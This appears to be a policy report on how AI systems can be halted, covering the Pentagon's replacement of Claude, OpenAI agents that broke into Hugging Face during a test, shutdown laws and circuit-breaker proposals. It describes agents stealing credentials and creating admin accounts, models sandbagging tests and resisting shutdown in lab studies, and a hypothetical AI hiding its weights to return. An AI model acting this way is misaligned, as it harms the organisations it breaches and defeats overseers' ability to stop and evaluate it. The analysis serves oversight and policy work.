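The earlier order grew out of a contract dispute. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how deeply the government had come to rely on Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies began using it in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used special versions called Claude Gov, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Defence contractors also built Claude into their own products, the best known of which is Maven, an intelligence platform run by the software company Palantir.

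In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on the mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that kill without human control. It said Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

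On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. It refused. WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems* reports that about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but allowed six months to phase it out. Hegseth then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label normally meant for suppliers with links to hostile countries, and barred military contractors from doing business with it. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion.

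The government called Claude a danger to national security but planned to keep using it until the end of the summer. This was partly because the United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after the announcement, and the military was using Claude in those operations. But a government that seriously suspected sabotage would not keep using the model for six months. The order makes more sense as a very hostile change of supplier.

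### Why replacing a model takes months

Switching models can be quick, since in a well-designed program an engineer may only have to send the same requests to a different company's model. Most of the work is adapting everything people have set up around the model.

Before a model can handle secrets, the systems it runs on must be approved and its supplier needs security clearance, which took Anthropic 18 months of vetting to get. A supplier that already had approval could start much sooner, but on 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, still expected to need more than a month just to begin the move to another supplier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

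Someone also has to find everywhere the old model is used. The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to search their systems for Anthropic products and remove them all by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026). This is difficult because a contractor may use another company's tool that sends requests to Claude in the background. It may also have software that Claude helped to write, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as an Anthropic product.

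Then people have to rebuild their workflows. Instructions that one model follows well may confuse another, so staff have to rewrite and test them. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* expected the move to be hardest on the most skilled users, who had customised their workflows most and knew Claude's weaknesses best. An expert interviewed for the article worried about *automation bias*, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. The expert expected staff to keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made new ones.

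Switching to a more accurate model can give worse results at first. Suppose Claude makes ten mistakes in every thousand reports, and nine of them are wrong dates. Analysts have learned to check the dates, so only one mistake gets through. The new model makes eight mistakes, but only two involve dates. If the analysts keep checking only the dates, six mistakes get through instead of one until they learn what else to check.

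Users disagreed about how much they had lost. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. Michael was responsible for the move, so he had reason to praise it. Another official, who asked for anonymity, told Vincent that they paid for Claude at home and did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. But that official mostly blamed limits of the Pentagon's AI portal, GenAI.mil, that a new model would not have fixed. Staff couldn't use it to build agents or connect a model to their email.

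### Missing the deadline

The deadline itself was rather vague. Six months from Trump's announcement was 27 August, and 180 days from the order of 6 March was 2 September. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, gave 29 September as the date by which the military and its contractors had to remove all Anthropic software. Reports of progress came mostly from the people in charge:

| Date in 2026 | State of the move |
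|---|---|
| 17 March | Still more than a month from starting |
| June | About two-thirds complete, according to Michael |
| 10 September | About 90% complete, according to Michael |
| Late September | Claude still in use, according to former officials and contractors |
| 5 October | Finished, according to a Pentagon official |

By these figures, the last third of the work took about as long as the first two-thirds. Michael may not have counted the same things each time, but the pattern is believable because organisations tend to move the easy cases first and leave the customised ones until the end.

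Accounts differ on when Maven stopped using Claude. On 10 September Michael said that all of Palantir's work had moved to other models "months ago". A BBC investigation, summarised in Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), found that Claude was still part of Maven more than a month after Hegseth's deadline. Its mostly anonymous sources said the military had used Claude until late September to collect and analyse intelligence and in operations against Iran. If they are right, the military kept Claude longest for its most important work, perhaps after most of Maven had moved to other models.

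Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the Pentagon no longer used Claude and that the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Palantir supplies the military, so Sankar was unlikely to criticize the Pentagon's decision on television. But no public report describes an operation that failed because of the switch. The long overlap probably helped, since staff could keep using Claude until each replacement worked.

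The Pentagon has also stopped relying on a single supplier. Michael called it a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, that the department had been "solely reliant on one model". Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that on 31 August ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work. The Pentagon has been bringing several models into its classified systems too. With more than one model already approved and in use, replacing one should be considerably faster next time.

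### What the courts decided

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, because Hegseth had used two different laws against it. The results contradict each other.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given it no proper chance to respond. She also struck down Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. But she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, so the ruling did not bring Claude back. The second designation was still in force, and a week later Michael announced that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

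An appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

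The judges' worry about an unexpected shutdown is reasonable in general, but the facts in Lin's ruling make one seem less likely here. Once Claude Gov is running on a government system, Anthropic cannot access it or see how the military uses it, and the company's two restrictions exist only as contract terms. The government first argued that Anthropic had a hidden way in, then backed away from the claim. A model can still refuse a request because of its training, as happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. But that agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

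### How much either order resembles an emergency stop

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening because everyone reached it through services that the company could cut off. It could not have switched off Claude in the Pentagon's systems. Only the military and its contractors could do that, one system at a time. The government wants it this way because, understandably, it doesn't want a supplier to be able to shut off software the military uses. But if Anthropic discovered a dangerous fault in Claude Gov, it could only ask the government to stop using it.

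Much of the remaining difference comes from how long the models had been in use. Fable 5 had been available for three days, while Claude had been in military use for more than a year. People gradually connect a useful model to their other tools, forget how they worked before, and stop maintaining the alternative. A halt therefore becomes more disruptive the longer a model stays in use, even if the model never changes. The June halt doesn't show that switching off a leading model generally causes little disruption.

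The June shutdown is better evidence about emergency stops than the military's phase-out of Claude. It came without warning, and it showed that a willing company can withdraw a model worldwide within hours, with most users falling back on something else. The phase-out was never urgent, so its length doesn't show how fast the military could have stopped. Staff could presumably have cut Claude off in a day or two if they had been ready to do without it, but the phase-out took seven months because it was meant to spare them that.

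Neither order tested whether people can stop a model that is causing harm. In February officials resented Anthropic's limits on how they could use Claude, and in June they feared what users might do with Fable 5. No model tried to keep running, and nobody had to hunt for copies it had made of itself. If the Pentagon had found in early March that Claude was corrupting intelligence reports, it would have had to either keep using a model it couldn't trust or do without one in the first days of a war.

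## How stopping an AI system differs from stopping a market or a grid

In July 2026, ten days after Claude Fable 5 returned, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models and data. Both companies had to stop agents that were already causing harm. An *agent* is a language model plus a program that carries out the model's instructions, so the agent can run code, send messages or spend money without a person approving every step.

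### Two companies stop the same agents

| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems over a weekend |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had removed an AI-driven intruder, source unknown |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its own data |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate one of its tests |
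| 20 July | OpenAI realised that its agents were probably the intruder |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved |
| 29 July | OpenAI shut down a leftover version from the same family of models |

Hugging Face noticed the activity first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring uses language models to pick out real threats from routine security data. Staff closed the hole, cancelled the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. OpenAI (2026) agrees that Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems.

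The source of the break-in became known only on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face had already cancelled two of those credentials.

Hugging Face could remove the agents from its systems without knowing whose they were, just as the London Metal Exchange could stop trading without understanding the nickel squeeze. But Hugging Face could protect only its own systems. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI did not stop the tests until it had investigated its own alert. If the agents had moved on to another company that week, Hugging Face could not have stopped them.

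### Four kinds of stop

The law professor Oren Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, compares AI agents with three older machines.

The simplest stop is the red button on an escalator. The danger is visible, anyone may press the button, and stopping is usually safe. But when an escalator near Boston trapped a man by his clothing in February 2026, riders walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

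A chemical plant is harder to stop because it holds heat, pressure and reactive material that a sudden shutdown could release, so trained operators have to shut it down in a set order. A stopped train endangers the one behind it. In 1898, London's Metropolitan Railway told the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay small explosive charges on the rails to warn the next driver.

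Perez argues that AI agents combine all these difficulties. People may have to stop them in the right order and in several places, and no single company controls every part. An agent may also work around the stop.

Most of the issues in stopping an AI system are familiar from markets, reactors and robotaxis. The pause in E-mini futures trading worked much like an escalator's stop button. San Francisco's robotaxis had the same problem as trains on a railway, because each stopped car could block the next. But these systems offer no precedent for a machine that resists being stopped.

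### Judging what cannot be measured

US exchanges can halt trading automatically after a 7% fall because everyone agrees on how to measure the fall. There is no agreed measure for deception or for an agent's misuse of its access. Perez thinks the usual failure is drift, in which an agent takes a series of reasonable steps that ends in a violation. He cites a study in which a simple monitor caught about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened.

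Whether such a monitor is accurate enough depends on what it stops. Suppose one task in 10,000 becomes dangerous, and the monitor catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of harmless tasks. In a million tasks, it would catch 95 dangerous ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. That is accurate enough for pausing one task while a person looks at it, but far too inaccurate to justify withdrawing a model that millions of people use.

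OpenAI had monitoring data before the break-in but misjudged it. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which staff traced to agents in a test. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline and made repairs, then resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company missed several warning signs, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, which probably made signs of hacking less surprising than they should have been.

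Companies can measure some of what agents do, such as how much money they spend or how many files they delete. A preset limit of the kind Knight Capital lacked would stop an agent that suddenly made thousands of payments, whatever the reason, but not one that leaked a single secret document.

Unlike a share price, an AI model can also distort the evidence used to decide whether to halt it. Perez points to experiments in which models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. A regulator who relied on such tests might see no reason for a halt.

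### Where to stop an agent, and who can

An exchange can easily stop a contract that trades only on its own computers. Shares trade in many places, but every US venue now has to observe the same halt. A similar arrangement could work for a model that its developer offers through a few cloud companies.

An agent has more parts than a model alone, and different companies often control them. Perez lists six places to stop one:

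| What to stop | Who usually controls it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model company | The program may still carry out earlier instructions |
| Access to tools, such as email | Company using the agent | The program may try another route |
| The server running the agent's program | Company using the agent, or its cloud provider | The program can start again elsewhere |
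| The servers running the model | Model company | The program keeps running |
| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls cover buying chips, not using them |
| The electricity | Utility or data centre | The power cut may damage the agent's records |

The second row is often the best place to start. A language model only produces text, which has no effect until a program acts on it. Cancelling that program's passwords therefore works whatever the model writes, provided someone knows which passwords it has.

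That condition is hard to meet when a company has bought its AI from several suppliers. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, lists cloud providers, shared software and companies that run models for others among the things an AI system depends on. A fault in one of these can affect organisations with no other connection to each other. A hospital and a water company might need to stop the same model on the same day without either knowing that the other uses it.

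### Nobody can recall a downloaded model

Some developers let anyone download a model's *weights*, the numbers produced by training that a computer needs to run the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without contacting the developer, so the developer can stop offering the download but cannot switch off copies that people already have.

Even when the authorities know who has a model, they may struggle to confirm that it is gone. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. The commission relied on the company's sworn statement that it had done so. Perez notes that people can copy weights quickly, and that further training can make a copy hard to recognise. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that the whole family of research models was shut down, but six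 days later they shut down one they had missed on the company's own computers.

Downloaded weights also helped the defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines, so no supplier could block its requests or withdraw the model during the emergency.

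### What an agent leaves half done

Stopping an agent doesn't unsend its messages or restore the records it changed, just as suspending nickel trading didn't undo the morning's trades. Perez adds that many agents now in use lack a reliable way to reverse their actions.

Suppose that an agent is paying 400 invoices and somebody stops it after 250. If its replacement starts from the beginning, it pays 250 suppliers twice. If it starts with number 251, it may skip a payment that the agent had ordered but the bank had not completed. Someone has to compare the agent's records with the bank's before anything restarts. (Giving each payment a unique reference, so that the bank can reject duplicates, would prevent most of the trouble.)

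Machinery standards distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing a machine to a controlled stop first. AI agents need both options. If an agent is stealing data, its operator should cut it off immediately, even if that leaves work half-finished. An agent that is only writing clumsy invoices can finish the current one before it stops.

People who stop an agent also have to make safe whatever it leaves behind. In 2013 a train full of crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. Its hand brakes were too weak to hold it alone, and its air brakes needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as the railway's instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Similarly, if an agent turns off a security check to make a repair and somebody stops it before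 it turns the check back on, the system stays exposed. After the July break-in, OpenAI's staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created.

### Do models resist being switched off?

In laboratory tests, models from several companies have sabotaged or evaded attempts to shut them down. The usual objection is that the tests are contrived, since researchers set up a conflict between finishing a task and allowing a shutdown. The models also often identify the scenario as a likely test, and nobody knows how often they would resist shutdown in ordinary use. Perez accepts these objections and concludes that the tests show resistance is possible without showing that it is common.

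He classed only two of 1,213 recorded AI incidents as resistance. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025 the chatbot Grok kept raising a political topic in unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither case is good evidence that a model was trying to avoid being switched off.

Agents can also obey too readily. Perez describes a case in which a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent then followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator rights. Both problems are good reasons to put the stop outside the model, where the model cannot disable it and a stranger cannot trigger it with a message.

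### What 1,213 incidents show

Perez took his cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm and near misses. He set aside 80 incidents to develop his method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. For each incident, the models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether anything else could have stopped it. Perez settled most disagreements by rules he had fixed in advance and decided some of the hardest cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

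In 972 of these cases, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Companies withdrew it in 76, government agencies ordered a stop in 58 and courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut it off in 34. A technical control inside the system stopped it in only 32.

For the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez judged that someone could have used an existing stop in 340. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something was missing. Usually it was the legal authority to stop the system or make someone else do so. For example, US courts used a program called COMPAS for years to predict reoffending, although critics had documented its errors and racial bias, and no institution suspended it. In other cases, the technology did not exist yet. The balance depended heavily on the type of harm:

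| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Share that was legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

For agents, the technology was missing in 30 cases and the authority was missing in five. Of the 30, 23 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. The study therefore provides much more evidence about driverless cars than about the kind of agent that broke into Hugging Face.

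The 80% figure does not mean that four out of five attempts to stop an AI system fail. Many harms, such as a fake video, are complete before anyone could step in. The database also records things that went wrong, so it will miss many cases in which somebody quietly stopped a system in time.

The classifications are uncertain too. The two models' classifications matched in 80% of incidents on what stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. When Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had matched, he changed five. His rule of counting fake media as a legal gap also accounts for some of the high legal shares in the table. The definition of a stop is also imprecise. Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a fatal crash in 2018 counts as one, but a shopping centre's withdrawal of its security robots days after one hit a child does not.

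The finding that companies and authorities stop more systems than built-in switches do is probably sound, because the gap is so large. The split between legal and technical causes is much less certain.

### Where AI is easier to stop

An AI company can keep an older model ready to take over, while an electricity company can't keep a spare national grid. The older model may be worse, but customers have used it before and know its faults. This works only if the company keeps enough computers to run the older model and that model doesn't have the fault that caused the halt.

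Relying on a competitor is riskier. Suppose three companies each serve a third of all users and run at 70% of capacity. If one stops and its users split evenly between the other two, each would need 105% of its capacity. Both would have to turn people away, or slow down as Amazon's servers did in 2025.

A model that few people use is especially easy to stop. OpenAI's shutdown of its research model did not affect customers, because only a few of its own staff used it. The best time to find a dangerous fault is therefore before release, when a halt disrupts few people.

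A model is also easier to restart than a power grid. A company can start as many identical copies as its computers can hold, and the model is unchanged after a month switched off. (Any fault is unchanged too, so somebody has to fix it or block its effects first.)

AI companies can practise shutdowns more easily than grid operators. A company could, for example, move 1% of its customers to an older model for an hour every month and see what stops working.

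## Laws and proposals for stopping AI systems

When the US government wanted to restrict Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had no law made for stopping an AI model, so it used an export control. Six weeks later, two members of Congress proposed such a law. A few other governments already have such powers, though most of these powers suit the slow withdrawal of a faulty product better than an emergency.

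### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the largest AI companies to keep the technical means to:

- stop a model from producing output
- cut off all of its users
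- cut off particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the whole system down

The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others through an online service or something similar, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test exempts every model in the year of its release, and would have exempted Fable 5. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, could fix this in its yearly updates to the definitions.

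The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and the action would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

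Companies that neglected their general duties could pay up to $2 million a day, and those that broke the rules on emergency orders up to $20 million. A company that earns $20 billion a year from a model takes in about $55 million a day, so the fine alone might not make it stop. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

When the agency writes its rules, the bill requires it to consider milder measures than a shutdown, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. The agency must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. But it only has to consider these things, and only when writing the rules, so a Secretary who issued an emergency order would have no explicit duty to check what else the halt would stop. The Texas grid operator did not foresee that its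 own orders would cut off gas supplies to power stations, even though it knew far more about electricity than the department is likely to know about every business that uses a model.

The bill also has no rule for ending an order, or for what a company must show before it restarts the model. US stock traders know that a halt triggered by a 7% fall will last 15 minutes, but an AI company's customers would not know whether to wait or start looking for another supplier.

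### What counts as losing control

The bill lists four kinds of covered incident:

1. An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
3. It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing safety restrictions without permission, disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

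Only the second definition has a threshold of harm. An agent that quietly changed a security setting to finish its work faster could meet the fourth even if it caused no harm. If a company's agents carried out 100 million tasks a day and one in a million involved something like this, the company would have 100 covered incidents to report every day, and each could justify some order. The requirement of proportionality should prevent a national shutdown over one setting, but it leaves a great deal to the Secretary's judgement.

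The definitions may also miss the two events that prompted the bill. Its sponsors say that it addresses both the Hugging Face break-in and the Fable 5 affair, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). But the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The government's lawyers could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The Fable 5 case looks harder to fit, because officials feared what people would do with the model once they got past its safeguards, and no one had reported that it pursued goals of its own. If the same problem arose again, the government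 might well have to rely on export law, as it did before.

### For and against the bill

Supporters argue that people will trust AI with more important work if somebody can reliably stop it. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," said Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. The sponsors also cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. Support for the general idea doesn't settle who should be able to order a shutdown or on what evidence.

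The catch, according to *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026), is that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. This objection is serious because, a month after the bill appeared, a federal judge found that the administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The bill offers some protection, since the Secretary would have to explain each order to Congress and the company could go to court. But the Secretary would not have to publish the reasons, and the bill exempts companies' confidential submissions from freedom of information laws. Outsiders could therefore be unable to check the evidence for a halt, as they were in June.

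Foreign governments are also increasingly uneasy about Washington's control over models that people use around the world, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The day before the bill was introduced, Reuters reported that the US Secretary of State wanted diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" in American technology, an effort the bill's title is unlikely to have helped.

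In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Nikki Bhargava predicts opposition because the controls are "costly and burdensome" to build. Shutting down a model that a company runs on its own service is probably cheap, since Anthropic did it in an evening with no such law in place. The milder measures, which are the most likely to make a halt tolerable, would cost more because the company has to build separate controls for separate capabilities and keep an older model ready. Bhargava adds that some businesses already ask their AI suppliers for stop controls in contracts, which suggests that those businesses think the controls are worth paying for.

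At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. If it doesn't, he can reintroduce it, and he will be better placed to promote it because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November and will control the House from January.

### Europe's stop button

The European Union's AI Act already requires a way to stop high-risk AI systems, such as those that help to run critical infrastructure or select job applicants. Under Article 14(4)(e), makers must let the people who oversee a system interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

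The organisation using the system decides when to press the button, and as Perez points out, no public authority has any power over that decision. The Act also leaves open what a safe state is. That hardly matters for software that ranks job applicants, which people can simply switch off. But if the software controls a chemical plant's cooling, somebody has to work out which pumps should keep running after the halt, and for how long. The software's maker may not know the plant well enough to do this, and the plant's staff may not know the software well enough.

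A different part of the Act covers general-purpose models such as Claude and ChatGPT. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a company to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it under Article 93(1)(c). The Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Perez classes this as a power over whether a model is on the market, as distinct from a power to stop a running system. The difference is small for a model that people can reach only through its developer's service, because customers lose the model when the company withdraws it. It matters much more for a model that people have downloaded.

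National authorities have similar powers over high-risk systems that break the rules. They can give the company up to 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall the system. That is reasonable for a badly documented product but far too long for a fault like Knight Capital's, which did its damage in 45 minutes.

### Seven laws out of forty

Perez looked for stopping provisions in forty laws, standards and corporate policies on AI. Only seven contained a binding requirement:

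| Law | Main stopping provision |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems need a stop control, and authorities can take systems and models off the market |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people |
| South Korea, Framework Act on AI | A minister can order a company to end a safety violation, after an investigation |
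| Vietnam, Law on AI | Companies must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and agencies can require this too |
| China, 2023 rules on generative AI | Regulators can suspend a service whose provider refuses to correct violations |
| China, 2026 rules on human-like AI | Providers must limit or stop a service when they find a major security threat |
| California, AI Transparency Act | A provider must cancel a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-made content |

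Only the EU Act, the first Korean law and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a running system. Perez considers Vietnam's division of duties the clearest. The Korean emergency power is probably weaker than it sounds, because every central agency holds it and no particular office has to prepare to use it.

The low total partly reflects what Perez counted. Thirteen of the forty are state laws about companion chatbots, and another nine are technical standards and voluntary frameworks. He also left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving, so the total excludes California's rules for clearing robotaxis from an emergency. His more important finding is that none of the seven fully covers who coordinates a stop, what evidence they must preserve, and when the system may run again. The Kill Switch Act would cover preserving evidence fairly well, coordination less well,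 and restarting not at all.

Other American measures do not provide for halting AI systems. Laws in California and New York require developers to report certain critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but do not authorize anyone to interrupt the model. A voluntary accord that President Trump and AI executives signed on 29 September 2026 recommends internal controls and outside audits but does not mention halts.

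Perez wants the law to require a working stop at every point where someone could halt an agent. He would also give authorities emergency powers over the infrastructure that agents run on, and give regulators and independent evaluators access to the evidence. He wants fallbacks for when stops fail, including some that don't rely on AI.

### Falling back on a weaker model

The Kill Switch Act's option of moving work to an earlier version could operate much like Anthropic's classifiers, which already send blocked requests to an older Claude model. The company would keep the older model running on some of its computers. When a halt began, software would redirect all requests, or only the dangerous kinds, to the older model and withdraw permissions it doesn't need.

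People then have to handle whatever the older model can't. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims a day and its AI normally settles 95% of them without help. If the older model can settle only 80%, the number left for staff rises from 500 to 2,000. To measure this increase, the insurer has to switch models on an ordinary working day, because its supplier's assurance that a backup exists doesn't show how many claims the backup can settle.

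A backup can also inherit the fault, as FirstEnergy's second alarm server did in Ohio in 2003. An older model that takes over an agent's notes, passwords and half-finished plan could continue the task that caused the halt. The older model should start with new passwords and records that people have checked.

### Showing that people can run the plant

The safest fallback for a power station or a water company may be staff who can manage without AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a "slow capture" in which people come to rely on AI over several years and gradually lose the skills to do without it. They could still switch it off, but the consequences would be too severe to accept.

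A regulator could ask companies to show that this has not happened. The staff would turn the AI off for a full shift, run the plant themselves and then turn the AI back on. Suppose the AI at a waterworks makes 120 adjustments an hour to pumps and valves, and the four operators on duty can safely make 15 each, or 60 in total. Unless some of the AI's adjustments are unnecessary, the company needs four more trained operators or a way to run the plant with half as many adjustments.

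Asking companies to certify that they are ready would be cheaper, but Texas power companies' declarations of winter readiness proved unreliable in 2021. Tests can also mislead, as they did for South Australia's two black-start stations. The exercise should therefore include bad conditions, such as a busy day or a failed sensor, and the company should repeat it after major changes to the plant or the AI.

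The exercises are risky because a tired operator may make a mistake that the AI would have avoided. A plant can limit this risk by starting with one process at a time. The larger expense is keeping enough skilled people on the payroll when the AI does most of their work, and a company under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to let them go.

### Breakers for accidents, escalation for attacks

Gruetzemacher proposes different responses to AI systems that run out of control by accident and those that deliberately resist people. For accidents he favours automatic circuit breakers, which act quickly and are easy to reset. For hostile systems he wants officials to escalate in steps, with more senior approval for each one. The measures in both cases depend on how serious the incident is:

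| Severity | Accident | Hostile system |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Automatic kill switches, limits on how fast a system can act, compulsory human checks | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems |
| Class 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing up national networks | Shutting down networks, denying the system computers |
| Class 2 | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down electricity and factories, at catastrophic cost, to prevent something worse |

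After an accident, it may be enough to break the connection that let the fault spread, but a hostile system could prepare to come back after being shut down. Gruetzemacher imagines one that hides pieces of its weights on people's phones and computers, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the system when officials seem to be relaxing their controls. He therefore wants each measure to stay in place until investigators have confirmed that the threat is gone. It may be impossible to confirm this completely, and keeping the measures in place that long could do more damage than the original incident.

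The plan depends on officials being able to tell an accident from an attack, which they often can't do in a real emergency. Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack in November 2025 when the cause was their own faulty file, and Hugging Face removed OpenAI's agents without knowing where they came from. A more practical plan would use a small automatic breaker first, whether the cause is an accident or an attack, and escalate if the activity comes back by another route.

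False alarms are also easier to tolerate at a small scale. If 1,000 sites each have a breaker that trips by mistake once every ten years, about two false stops will happen each week. If each lasts a few minutes and affects one site, few people will mind. Gruetzemacher accepts that automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2, because a single mistake there could be a disaster.

He also argues that a breaker should disconnect the system if the breaker itself fails. This rule needs care, because Spain's blackout spread through protective disconnections. If hundreds of hospitals and factories use AI systems with breakers of the same design, one faulty update could disconnect them all at the same time. Disconnection is a sensible default only where the remaining people or equipment can cope without the AI, and designers should vary the breakers or limit how many can trip at once.

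### Halting a data centre

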